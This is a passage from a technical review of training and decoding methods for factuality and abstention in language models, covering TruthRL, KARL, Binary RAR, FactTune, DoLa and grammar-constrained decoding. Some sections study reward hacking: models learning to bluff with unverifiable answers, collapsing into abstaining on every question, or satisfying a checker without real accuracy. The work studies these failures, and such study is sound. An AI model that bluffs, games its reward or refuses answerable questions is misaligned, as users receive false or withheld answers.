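Under the binary rule, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, so even an unlikely guess never scores worse than abstaining. The three-valued rule is the one Kalai and colleagues stated in their prompts, with a penalty of L = 1. The threshold L / (1 + L) is then one half, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

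The third row shows how GRPO can train a model to abstain. The rewards (−1, −1, 0, 0) have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so both abstentions get an advantage of +1. Reinforcing abstention is right for a question the model can't answer, but because the same network handles every question, the model can also start abstaining on questions it can answer. If it then abstains in every response to such a question, the rewards are all equal, so the advantages are zero and the group provides no further training signal.

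### A binary reward improves recall

The binary rule does have one clear benefit. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used it to train models to answer factual questions without documents or written reasoning. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in the training data, so the models could not improve by memorizing answers. The table shows the percentage of right answers for two of their three models. Rejection fine-tuning means repeatedly sampling answers from the model and training it on the right ones.

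| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, NQ | Llama-3.1-8B, PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B, NQ | Qwen2.5-7B, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 23.5 | 21.4 | 17.0 |
| SFT | 29.5 | 29.5 | 23.7 | 22.1 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 36.7 | 27.8 | 27.0 | 21.2 |
| DPO | 30.5 | 24.5 | 22.9 | 17.8 |
| GRPO | 46.4 | 31.4 | 34.1 | 22.3 |

GRPO beat SFT by a wide margin on NQ but only slightly on PopQA. Some of the NQ gain may come from learning what kind of answer counts as correct on that benchmark. That can't explain the whole gain, because training on one dataset also improved results on others. A 72-billion-parameter model also gained 15 points on NQ.

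Most of the facts were already in the model's weights, and reinforcement learning made correct answers that had been unlikely the most likely ones. Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question from the model before training it with GRPO. Among questions that the model had first answered wrongly, training corrected about 84% of those where at least 65 samples were right, about 52% of those where 9 to 16 were right, and only 6% to 13% of those where none were. With one or two attempts per question, the trained model did about as well as the original model with 16 or 32. With 256 attempts, the two did nearly equally well.

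The most useful training questions were ones the model almost never got right. Questions it answered wrong in all 128 samples made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain, because the model still occasionally got one right during training and GRPO reinforced that answer. However, no training method helped much on SimpleQA, where the models scored 4% to 5% before training.

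### TruthRL

A model trained this way still guesses when it doesn't know. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) replaced the binary reward with the three-valued one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on questions from CRAG, a benchmark for retrieval systems, and tested them on CRAG, NQ, and two benchmarks that require combining several facts, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table shows Llama's averages over the four benchmarks, as percentages of all questions. R-Tuning is SFT with "I don't know" as the target answer for questions the model never got right in 256 attempts. RLKF is an earlier method of teaching models to refuse such questions.

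| Llama-3.1-8B | Right / wrong, no retrieval | Net | Right / wrong, with retrieval | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 32.1 / 53.1 | −20.9 | 37.7 / 54.1 | −16.4 |
| SFT | 24.8 / 75.2 | −50.3 | 41.1 / 58.9 | −17.8 |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 31.7 / 56.8 | −25.1 | 37.7 / 53.5 | −15.8 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9 / 33.5 | −13.6 | 40.1 / 48.8 | −8.7 |
| RL from human feedback | 20.7 / 57.8 | −37.1 | 42.9 / 49.6 | −6.6 |
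| RLKF | 24.9 / 34.7 | −9.8 | 37.0 / 35.4 | +1.6 |
| DPO | – | – | 41.0 / 51.1 | −10.1 |
| DPO, best of four rounds | – | – | 44.3 / 31.7 | +12.6 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 36.7 / 63.3 | −26.7 | 52.2 / 47.7 | +4.5 |
| TruthRL | 31.0 / 20.5 | +10.5 | 44.4 / 18.8 | +25.6 |

TruthRL had the best net score in both settings. With retrieval, it produced 8 points fewer right answers than the binary reward, but also 29 points fewer wrong ones. Repeated DPO, which collects new answers from the model before each round, got as many questions right as TruthRL but many more wrong, and its fourth round undid most of the progress. This suggests that both the reward and continuous feedback on the model's current answers matter.

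These results also include all four combinations of retrieval and TruthRL, averaged over the same benchmarks:

| Measure and model | Neither | Retrieval | TruthRL | Both | Gain over best part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right minus wrong, Llama | −20.9 | −16.4 | 10.5 | 25.6 | +15.1 | +10.6 |
| Right minus wrong, Qwen | −38.7 | −7.9 | 5.7 | 23.1 | +17.4 | −13.4 |
| Right, Llama | 32.1 | 37.7 | 31.0 | 44.4 | +6.7 | +7.8 |
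| Right, Qwen | 22.7 | 38.6 | 18.6 | 37.6 | −1.0 | +3.1 |

Combining retrieval with TruthRL raises the net score much more than either method alone, for both models. The interactions have opposite signs because retrieval alone affected the models' wrong answers differently. It hardly changed Llama's, but it cut Qwen's from 61% to 47%, so for Qwen the two methods partly removed the same errors. After TruthRL, retrieval helped Qwen mainly by letting it answer more questions. Its abstentions fell from 68% to 48% and its right answers doubled, while its wrong answers rose slightly, from 12.9% to 14.6%. Retrieval alone gave Qwen slightly more right answers than the combination did.

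More abstention doesn't explain all of the improvement. For Llama with retrieval, correct answers rose from about 50% to 69% and wrong answers fell from 40% to 17% on CRAG questions that offer two candidates, such as "Which is larger, A or B?" Three judge models gave closely matching results for CRAG as a whole. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%, whereas R-Tuning made the model abstain on 91% of the problems. Models that started out stronger gained less. On CRAG with retrieval, the net score rose by 25.5 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama and by 10.9 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen.

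The grader matters as much as the reward. When Wei and colleagues replaced the judge model with simple matching rules during training, Llama answered only 3.6% of CRAG questions wrongly, but its net score (correct minus wrong answers) was −3.6, so it got almost none right. If rules reject correct answers for their phrasing, a model learns to abstain.

### When a model learns to answer nothing

Even with a good grader, the three-valued reward can teach a model to abstain on every question. *KARL* applied it to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on NQ, without documents. Early in training, groups that contained only wrong answers and abstentions far outnumbered the other groups that affect abstention, so training mainly pushed the model towards abstaining. With 64 questions in each training batch, the model soon abstained on everything and stopped learning. Larger batches prevented the full collapse,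 but accuracy still dropped early in training.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, explain why the KL penalty fails to prevent this. Suppose the model answers with probability P = σ(v), where v is a logit that training adjusts and v₀ is its starting value. The reward pushes v by

P × (1 − P) × (expected points from answering)

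and the KL penalty pulls it back by

β × P × (1 − P) × (v − v₀)

Both contain the factor P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. As the model's answer rate approaches zero, the pressure to answer more often therefore weakens along with the pressure to answer less often.

According to Che and colleagues, the collapse into abstention needs three conditions: answering every question loses points on average, abstaining is a separate action, and the questions share the mechanism that determines whether the model answers. Training on hard questions can then stop the model from answering easy ones. They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy and hard questions, using an RL method that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering across 500 easy questions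 fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% right. When the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast. The model answered almost nothing for about 6,000 steps before recovering on most of the questions. A developer could easily miss such a collapse, because the average reward rises from negative towards zero, which looks like progress.

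The first condition helps to explain why TruthRL didn't collapse. On CRAG with retrieval, Llama started with more right answers (48.8%) than wrong ones (43.5%), so answering already earned points on average. On NQ in *KARL*, by contrast, it started with 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong. But this explanation is incomplete, because Qwen without retrieval started with far more wrong answers than right ones on CRAG and still answered a third of the questions after training.

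A larger penalty for errors also fails to make the model more careful in the intended way, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which cancels the penalty's size. For example, rewards of (−9, −9, 0, 0) give the same advantages as (−1, −1, 0, 0). Once the model abstains so often that a group of eight responses contains at most one answer, that answer's advantage is +2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whatever the penalty. A penalty of 9 should make the model answer only when it is at least 90% sure, but in this case GRPO trains it towards a threshold of 50%.

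*KARL*'s remedy makes the reward depend on the group. If at least one answer is right, the question counts as answerable, and abstentions get −1, the same as wrong answers. If none is right, abstentions get +1. In the first of two stages, half the questions use a binary reward (1 for right, 0 for anything else), which ignores groups without a right answer and so removes the pressure to abstain on them. In the second stage, all questions use the group-dependent reward. These are the results for Llama on NQ:

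| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| Binary reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | +12.6 |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | +23.4 |
| KARL, first stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% | +19.2 |
| KARL, group-dependent reward throughout | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% | +22.0 |
| KARL, both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | +26.0 |

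The two stages together do better than either kind of training alone, though the net gain over the three-valued reward is modest. KARL had the better net score in seven of eight comparisons across two models and four benchmarks. The exception was Qwen on NQ, where the three-valued reward scored +6.8 and KARL scored +2.1. The first stage must also preserve some abstention. When it used only the binary reward, the model stopped abstaining, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce.

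Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep the three-valued reward but add 1 − 2p to the advantage of abstaining, where p is the share of the group's attempted answers that are right. They add this term after normalization because changing the reward would also shift the group's mean, which on hard questions weakens the signal for a rare right answer. After training on TruthRL's 656 CRAG questions, the model with this adjustment made better abstention decisions on 17 of 31 datasets than the model with the three-valued reward alone. With a single training run, this is weak evidence of an improvement. The adjustment is also unlikely to prevent a collapse, because it makes abstention even more attractive in groups with no right answer.

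### Leaving abstention until after training

Che and colleagues take abstention out of training altogether. The model must always answer, and it also learns to report a confidence c. Its reward is

α × Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The system abstains only in use, when c is below a threshold that the developer can change at any time. The last two terms reward honest confidence, but they are not enough alone. A model that is right 40% of the time and says so averages 0.76 points from them, while one that is right 10% of the time and says so averages 0.91, so it could gain by getting worse. Setting α above 1 removes that incentive. With α = 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from answering 47% of questions to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. A small added classifier read the confidence from the model's internal activity, so it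 is unclear whether the method works with confidence stated in words.

In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training a model to abstain has any advantage over this kind of separation. They compared methods at the same coverage, which is the share of questions answered. At fixed coverage, a method can lower the error rate only by answering more accurately or by choosing better which answers to withhold. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions wrong, but it abstains on 30, including 25 of those 50. That leaves 25 errors in 70 answers, or 36%. If training also corrects four of the remaining errors, the rate falls to 30%.

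Across three models and three benchmarks, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL abstained on were ones the untrained model had got wrong. When the untrained model abstained using a confidence threshold instead, the figure was 84.6% with confidence based on semantic entropy, which measures how much several sampled answers differ in meaning, and 59.5% with a cruder estimate based on the answer's probability. So TruthRL's abstentions were about as well targeted as those from the semantic entropy threshold, and its remaining advantage came from better answers.

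Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models with a binary reward and afterwards applied a confidence threshold, using a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input to estimate confidence. At matched coverage, the average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's and 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's. The lead over TruthRL is small, and the method won only 17 of 27 comparisons against it. However, the method also lets developers adjust how cautious the system is without retraining it. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, retraining TruthRL with a different reward for abstaining hardly changed its coverage. In Wei and colleagues' own test on CRAG, raising that reward from −0.5 to +0.5 increased abstentions from 15% to 34%, so how much the reward affects abstention seems to depend on the data.

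Binary-reward training lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons between the same threshold with and without the training. This comparison is the more important one for combining interventions. The benefits of training and thresholding compound here because training improves the answers and thresholding determines which ones to give.

### Binary rewards for long answers

A long answer can contain dozens of claims, so a single reward for the whole text gives little indication of which ones are wrong. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, have the model split its answer into statements, check each against outside sources and convert the results into rewards for individual tokens. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, instead give the whole answer one reward. Their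 Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise.

Each training prompt comes with up to ten web pages collected in advance. During training, a keyword search finds the eight passages most relevant to the model's answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether they contradict it. Claims that the passages don't mention pass the check, so an answer can be rewarded even if it is ungrounded or false.

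Binary RAR uses an all-or-nothing score because partial credit encourages padding. If the reward is the share of claims that are supported, an answer with nine true claims and one false one gets 0.9, and adding ten trivial truths raises this to 0.95. Binary RAR gives both versions 0, and the model can raise the score only by removing or correcting the false claim.

Under this rule, "I don't know" gets the full reward because it contradicts nothing, so abstaining always scores at least as well as answering, however confident the model is. Only the KL penalty discourages abstaining, by keeping the model close to its original behaviour. When Chen and colleagues set the penalty too low, the model learned to write very short, uninformative answers.

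Qwen3-8B did well with a suitable penalty. The table shows the percentage of claims that were false in long answers (biographies and other factual topics) and the percentage of short answers that were wrong (on PopQA and on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions). AlpacaEval compares the quality of general answers, and the last column averages ten benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction-following.

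| Qwen3-8B | False claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| RL, judge's rating of quality | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| RL, share of supported claims | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| RL, Binary RAR | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 | 62.2 |

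On long answers, Binary RAR was only about 3 points better than rewarding the share of supported claims. Its main advantage there was preserving the quality of general answers. Rewarding overall quality made the model less factual, much as ordinary preference data did in DPO. Qwen3-4B's false claims fell by a similar amount, from 66.2% to 37.7%, and its other skills barely changed. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if the score on any of the ten benchmarks fell by more than 10%, which probably helped to preserve those skills.

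In the biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, almost entirely because the model made fewer false ones. The number of correct claims barely changed (8.8 before, 8.6 after). On PopQA, the model abstained on 55% of questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22% to 40%. When told to answer everything, it scored 20.6%, about the same as before training (20.2%). Binary RAR therefore made the model more selective without improving its recall. Yang and colleagues' binary reward did improve recall, but it did not encourage the model to be selective.

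### When the reward pays for a bluff

Abstention is one case of the general problem of rewarding responses that nobody checks. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied when such a reward teaches a model to bluff. In one of its tasks, the model judges whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can verify. It can also answer "correct", which no test can fully confirm, so that answer is always rewarded, even when the function is buggy and the answer is a bluff.

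Let b be the payment for the unchecked answer, r the payment for a verified bug and p the model's chance of finding a valid example when it tries. Trying earns p × r on average and bluffing earns b. If k of the n answers in a group are bluffs, the expected advantage of a bluff is

(n − k) / n × (b − p × r)

This version of GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Training should therefore favour honesty when p × r / b is above 1, where r is the reward for a verified bug and b is the reward for "correct". One model had p = 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b.

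Abstention fits the same formula if "I don't know" is treated as the unchecked answer. If a right answer earns +1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ, adding λ to every reward gives b = λ and r = 1 + λ. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that answered 70% of school mathematics problems correctly should therefore keep answering as long as λ is below about 2.3.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule in seven settings, covering code, mathematics and logic puzzles, with models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Some runs slightly below 1 also avoided collapse, because p rose during training and pushed the ratio past the threshold. To confirm this, the researchers replaced the checker with random rewards that were equally frequent at the start but did not depend on whether the example was valid. In nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the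 runs with a real checker avoided collapse, while all nine with random rewards collapsed. Most of the measured thresholds rest on one or two runs, so their exact positions are uncertain.

Increasing the reward for honesty helps only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, the two code models learned to call too many programs buggy, and they recognized only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct, compared with 80% and 74% before training.

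A collapsed model may still represent the truth internally. In the logic puzzles, the model had to say whether a conclusion followed from given rules. Even after it began calling almost every conclusion derivable, a simple classifier fitted to its activations before training still correctly ranked puzzles with derivable conclusions against those without at least 92% of the time.

Changing the order of training can prevent some of these failures. On the harder puzzles, training at a ratio of 0.92 from the start left the models 20% to 47% honest. When Bottman and Oblomkov first rewarded only verified answers, which raised p from 0.66 to 0.77, and then switched to the 0.92 ratio, three runs ended 78% to 82% honest. KARL's first stage similarly improves the model's answers before the pressure to abstain becomes strong.

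## Do decoding methods still help a model trained for factuality?

DoLa, a decoding method that favours tokens whose probability rises in a network's later layers, greatly improved the original LLaMA models. It did not improve the instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct when Sun tested it, perhaps because training had already made the same corrections. Running the decoding method on the same model before and after training can test this explanation. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* using FactTune, which trains a model to prefer the more accurate of its own answers.

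### How FactTune works

A professional fact-checker needs about nine minutes to check one biography written by a model, so Tian and colleagues automated the labelling:

1. For each prompt, such as "Write a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft", a model writes several answers by sampling at temperature 1: ten per biography and six per medical question.
2. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into single claims.
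3. A scoring method estimates how likely each claim is to be true. The answer's score is the average over its claims.
4. Every two answers to the same prompt form a preference pair, with the higher-scoring one preferred. Ten answers give up to 45 pairs.
5. The model goes through SFT on the sampled answers and then DPO on the pairs.

FactTune-FS scores claims with the FActScore procedure, in which a small model checks each claim against Wikipedia. FactTune-MC uses only a model's confidence. For example, GPT-3.5 turns the claim "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" into the question "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a Llama model answers it 20 times. The claim's score is the share of answers in the largest matching group, so 15 matching answers give a score of 0.75. A mistake that the model makes every time would therefore score 1.

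On biographies by Llama-2, the share of correct facts was 70.1% after SFT alone, 84.6% with FactTune-MC and 89.5% with FactTune-FS. Since FactTune-FS uses the same kind of checker in training and testing, the model might have learned to satisfy the checker instead of becoming more accurate. But human raters found a similar improvement, with the share of facts they judged correct rising from 58% to 85% in Llama-1's biographies and from 66% to 84% in its medical answers.

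### FactTune with DoLa

Tian and colleagues also ran DoLa on the SFT and FactTune-FS models. The table shows the percentage of correct facts for each model with and without DoLa.

| Model and task | SFT only | DoLa | FactTune | Both | Gain over best part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 56.8 | 75.4 | 81.2 | 86.4 | +5.2 | −13.4 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 70.1 | 69.6 | 89.5 | 86.5 | −3.0 | −2.5 |
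| Llama-1, medical | 63.0 | 57.6 | 70.7 | 76.7 | +6.0 | +11.4 |
| Llama-2, medical | 63.5 | 69.0 | 78.3 | 79.4 | +1.1 | −4.4 |

Combining DoLa with FactTune beats the better of the two alone in three cases out of four, but the combined gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains in only one. For Llama-1's biographies, DoLa alone adds 18.6 points and FactTune alone adds 24.4. Simple addition predicts 99.8% accuracy, but the pair reaches 86.4%. Most of this 13.4-point shortfall arises because each method has fewer errors to remove once the other is in place. DoLa alone removes 43% of the errors and FactTune alone removes 56%. If each removed the same share of the remaining errors when combined, the pair would reach 89.3%, so overlap between the methods accounts for only about 3 points of the shortfall.

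The positive interaction comes from Llama-1's medical answers, where DoLa lowered the SFT model's score by 5.4 points but raised the FactTune model's by 6.0. There is no obvious reason why factuality training should reverse DoLa's effect.

A higher share of correct facts can also hide a loss of information. These are the average numbers of correct and incorrect facts per response:

| Model and task | FactTune, correct / incorrect | FactTune with DoLa, correct / incorrect |
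|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, biographies | 14.81 / 3.75 | 12.44 / 2.00 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 17.06 / 2.00 | 16.22 / 2.65 |
| Llama-1, medical | 10.88 / 4.50 | 11.47 / 3.75 |
| Llama-2, medical | 12.53 / 3.47 | 12.56 / 3.44 |

In Llama-1's biographies, DoLa removed 1.75 false facts per response but also 2.37 true ones. In Llama-2's biographies, it removed true facts and added false ones. Only Llama-1's medical answers ended up with noticeably more true facts and noticeably fewer false ones.

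Tian and colleagues suggest that the two methods may work through complementary mechanisms, but the evidence is weak. The test sets cover 59 people and 50 medical conditions, and nearly all of the published averages are multiples of 1/32, which suggests that each comes from only 32 responses. If the share of correct facts varies between responses with a standard deviation of about 20 points, the standard error is 3.5 points for each average and about 7 points for the interaction. In that case, none of the four gains over the better method alone is clearly different from zero, and even the two largest interactions could be due to chance.

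The results are also unlikely to carry over to newer models. All the models had 7 billion parameters, and adding DoLa produced sizeable gains in only two cases, both on Llama-1. On Llama-2, it lowered scores by one point on average. *Steering off Course* (2025) ran DoLa on a wider range of models and found that most of its gains were not significant outside the Llama-1 and Pythia families. Since DoLa does little for most newer models anyway, training for factuality is probably not the reason it is redundant.

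### Decoding that uses the training signal

DoLa applies a general rule about layers, whatever the model was trained to do. Other methods score or contrast outputs at decoding time with the same signal that guides training. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, applied this idea to citations. Their models answer questions about long documents and cite numbered sentences after each statement. The reward for a citation is

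log P(statement | cited sentences only) − log P(statement | document without the cited sentences)

Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.2 when the model sees only the cited sentences and 0.01 when it sees only the rest of the document. The reward is ln(0.2/0.01), or about 3. An irrelevant citation scores much lower, because the statement becomes less likely when the model sees only the cited sentences and stays likely when they are removed.

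The system can use this reward in two ways. At decoding time, it samples ten candidate citations for each statement and keeps the best one. In preference tuning, it treats the selected citations as preferred and the original ones as rejected. The scores below combine GPT-4o's judgments of how fully the citations support each statement and how many of the cited sentences are relevant.

| Starting model | Neither | Best of ten | Preference tuning | Both | Gain over best part | Interaction |
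|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on an existing citation dataset | 73.8 | 77.5 | 77.9 | 79.1 | +1.2 | −2.5 |
| SFT on automatically generated citations | 65.7 | 67.3 | 69.9 | 71.5 | +1.6 | 0.0 |

The gains from tuning and selection overlap somewhat for the first model, but for the second, selection adds 1.6 points both before and after tuning. This is less overlap than one would expect, because the tuning teaches the model to write the citations that selection would have picked. Selection may still help because the model learns this imperfectly, so when it occasionally writes a poor citation, it can benefit from nine more attempts. The better citations did not make the answers more correct. The first model's answer correctness was 69.6 before preference tuning and 69.8 after it, and selection changes only the citations.

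In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) combined fine-tuning with contrastive decoding. They made a model write unfaithful answers by disabling 100 attention heads that copy information from the documents it is given. They then trained the model on faithful and unfaithful answers, each labelled with a "faithful" or "unfaithful" marker. When the trained model answers a question, the system computes the logits after each marker and exaggerates the difference between the two sets.

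| Share of statements the documents support | Ordinary SFT | Training with markers | Training and contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 73.0% | 80.0% | 82.4% |
| Llama-2-13B | 74.4% | 80.4% | 83.8% |

The contrast adds 2.3 and 3.4 points to a model already trained for faithfulness. It can't work without the training, because an untrained model has not learned what the markers mean, so the contrast can't be tested alone and its interaction with the training can't be calculated. As with context-aware decoding, part of the gain may come from less random sampling. On one of the five question sets, the larger model's answers covered 42.8% of the claims in the reference answers with the contrast, down from 48.1% without it.

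Decoding methods can still produce a large gain on an instruction-tuned model for reasons that have little to do with recall. *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* (2025) tested systems that search for documents over several steps. With Qwen2-7B-Instruct on HotpotQA, the overlap between the system's answers and the reference answers rose from 19.5 to 28.5 with context-aware decoding and to 32.6 with DoLa. For Llama, the gains were at most 1.3. Qwen also followed the required format more closely with these methods. In one example, the system using ordinary decoding wrote its answer in its notes but never submitted it. A direct constraint on the format might have prevented that error with less computation.

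### Forcing the output into a fixed form

A grammar is a set of rules that defines which outputs are valid, such as "a JSON object with a name and a date". In constrained decoding, the system works out which tokens could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the rest:

P_G(token) = P(token) / (sum of P over all allowed tokens), if the grammar allows the token, and 0 otherwise

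The finished output always follows the grammar. But the rule looks only one token ahead, which can distort the choice between valid outputs. Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues (2026), in *GrammarRL*, illustrate this with a model that wants to write "great" or "huge" when the grammar permits neither. Suppose the only valid phrases are "real disaster" and "major success", and the model assigns these probabilities:

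| Valid phrase | First word | Second word, given the first | Whole phrase | Share of all valid probability | Chance under masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| real disaster | 3% | 5% | 0.15% | 11% | 60% |
| major success | 2% | 60% | 1.2% | 89% | 40% |

The model gives "major success" eight times the probability of "real disaster", the other valid phrase. Masking still favours "real disaster", because "real" is slightly more likely at the first step and the mask then allows only "disaster". Rescaling hides the very low probability that the model originally gave "disaster" after "real".

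A similar distortion can turn uncertainty into a confident answer. Suppose a form field for whether vitamin D reduces flu risk permits only "yes" or "no". If the model gives 90% to "unclear", 6% to "yes" and 4% to "no", masking "unclear" raises "yes" to 60%. Greedy decoding would then output "yes", even though the model originally gave it only 6%. Adding "unclear" to the permitted values removes the problem.

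### A grammar on top of reinforcement learning

Training might make decoding constraints unnecessary by teaching the model to produce valid output without them. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by having models turn written descriptions of business processes into flowcharts in BPMN, a standard notation. They tested all 48 combinations of two models, two starting points (with and without SFT on example diagrams), six reward rules, and decoding with or without a grammar.

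The reward combines three scores between 0 and 1. The first measures compliance with 16 rules of the notation, the second uses 15 measures of how easy the diagram is to read, and the third uses seven measures of similarity to a reference diagram. The results below are for equal weights and no grammar, and the three scores cover only valid diagrams.

| Model and training | Valid diagrams, of 105 | Notation rules | Readability | Match with reference |
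|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 36 | 0.824 | 0.794 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT and RL | 102 | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, SFT | 78 | 0.869 | 0.807 | 0.595 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, SFT and RL | 101 | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 |

Rombach and colleagues give no numbers for the grammar's effect. They say it made no clear difference to the well-trained models and modestly increased the number of valid diagrams from the weaker ones. This is largely because the well-trained models had little room to improve. After RL, Llama failed on only three descriptions, so the grammar could have fixed three diagrams at most. The grammar also can't prevent every failure, because a correctly formatted file can still contain an arrow that breaks the rules of the notation.

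The reward rule had much larger effects. Giving the notation rules three-fifths of the weight lowered Llama's score on those rules from 0.926 to 0.662. Removing the penalty for invalid diagrams led Qwen to use almost the same simple template for every description. That version produced 104 valid diagrams out of 105 and had Qwen's highest readability score, 0.964, but it matched the reference diagrams less well than Qwen did with SFT alone. The smaller differences in the study are less trustworthy, because two programs that computed the same equal-weight reward produced Llama models that scored 0.926 and 0.869 on the notation rules.

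These are mostly measures of structure. The match with the reference diagram comes closest to measuring accuracy, and training hardly changed it. Llama gained about three points, and Qwen's small loss was not statistically significant. So neither a grammar nor a reward for good form is likely to make the content of factual text more accurate. A developer can require every claim to have a source field, but the model may fill it with a source that doesn't support the claim.

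### Training under the constraint

GrammarRL also applies the grammar during training, so the model learns to choose well among valid outputs. For each input, the model generates three samples under the grammar, and beam search adds a fourth candidate. Beam search keeps several partial outputs at once and returns the most likely complete one, so it can discard a poor first word such as "real".

A frozen copy of the model then scores each candidate without masking. The reward has two parts: the candidate's average log-probability given the input, and how well the copy can reconstruct the input from the candidate. The second part penalizes vague outputs that would fit almost any input. The method needs no human labels. Reinforcement learning then compares the candidates within each group, much as GRPO does.

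Tuccio and colleagues tested the model with and without training, each with both greedy decoding and beam search. All four conditions used the grammar, so the comparison shows whether search at decoding time still helps after training. The tasks were translating English into written sign-language glosses, classifying scientific abstracts, and listing the names in a text. Scores measure agreement with reference answers, from 0 to 100.

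| Task and model size | Greedy | Beam search | Training | Both | Gain over best part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses, 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 | 54.1 | −2.9 | −7.7 |
| Glosses, 3B | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.6 | 67.1 | −1.5 | −5.0 |
| Glosses, 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 | 74.5 | −0.9 | −3.0 |
| Abstracts, 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 | 39.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Abstracts, 3B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 49.2 | 50.1 | +0.9 | −0.6 |
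| Abstracts, 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 | 56.7 | +0.7 | −2.7 |
| Names, 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 | 59.8 | +0.8 | −13.5 |
| Names, 3B | 68.1 | 81.9 | 81.2 | 83.5 | +1.6 | −11.5 |
| Names, 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 | 80.1 | −5.6 | −9.1 |

In all nine cases, combining training with beam search improves the score by less than the sum of their separate gains. The combination beats the better of the two methods alone in only four cases, and by at most 1.6 points. Training and beam search correct many of the same errors, as expected given that the beam-search output is one of the candidates in training. When the 8-billion-parameter model listed names, beam search without training scored highest of the four conditions. Each model was trained only once, so differences of about a point are weak evidence, but a negative interaction in all nine cases is unlikely to be due to chance.

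The two parts of the reward show the opposite pattern in one case. When classifying abstracts, the smallest model scored 28.8 after training with the first part alone and 30.9 with the second alone, both well below the untrained model's 38.4. It scored 39.4 with an equal mixture. Apparently, each part prevents a shortcut that the other allows. But when the largest model listed names, it scored higher with the first part alone than with the mixture (86.1 against 78.7).

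These scores reflect content more than the BPMN rules do, because every output is valid and only the right labels, names or glosses earn points. They don't measure whether prose is true. The input contains all the information needed, so the tasks resemble grounded extraction more than recall. In a system that extracts facts from a document into a fixed form, training under the constraint could plausibly replace a compute-heavy search. These results give no reason to expect such training to improve recall of facts missing from the document.

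### Guided decoding in a retrieval system

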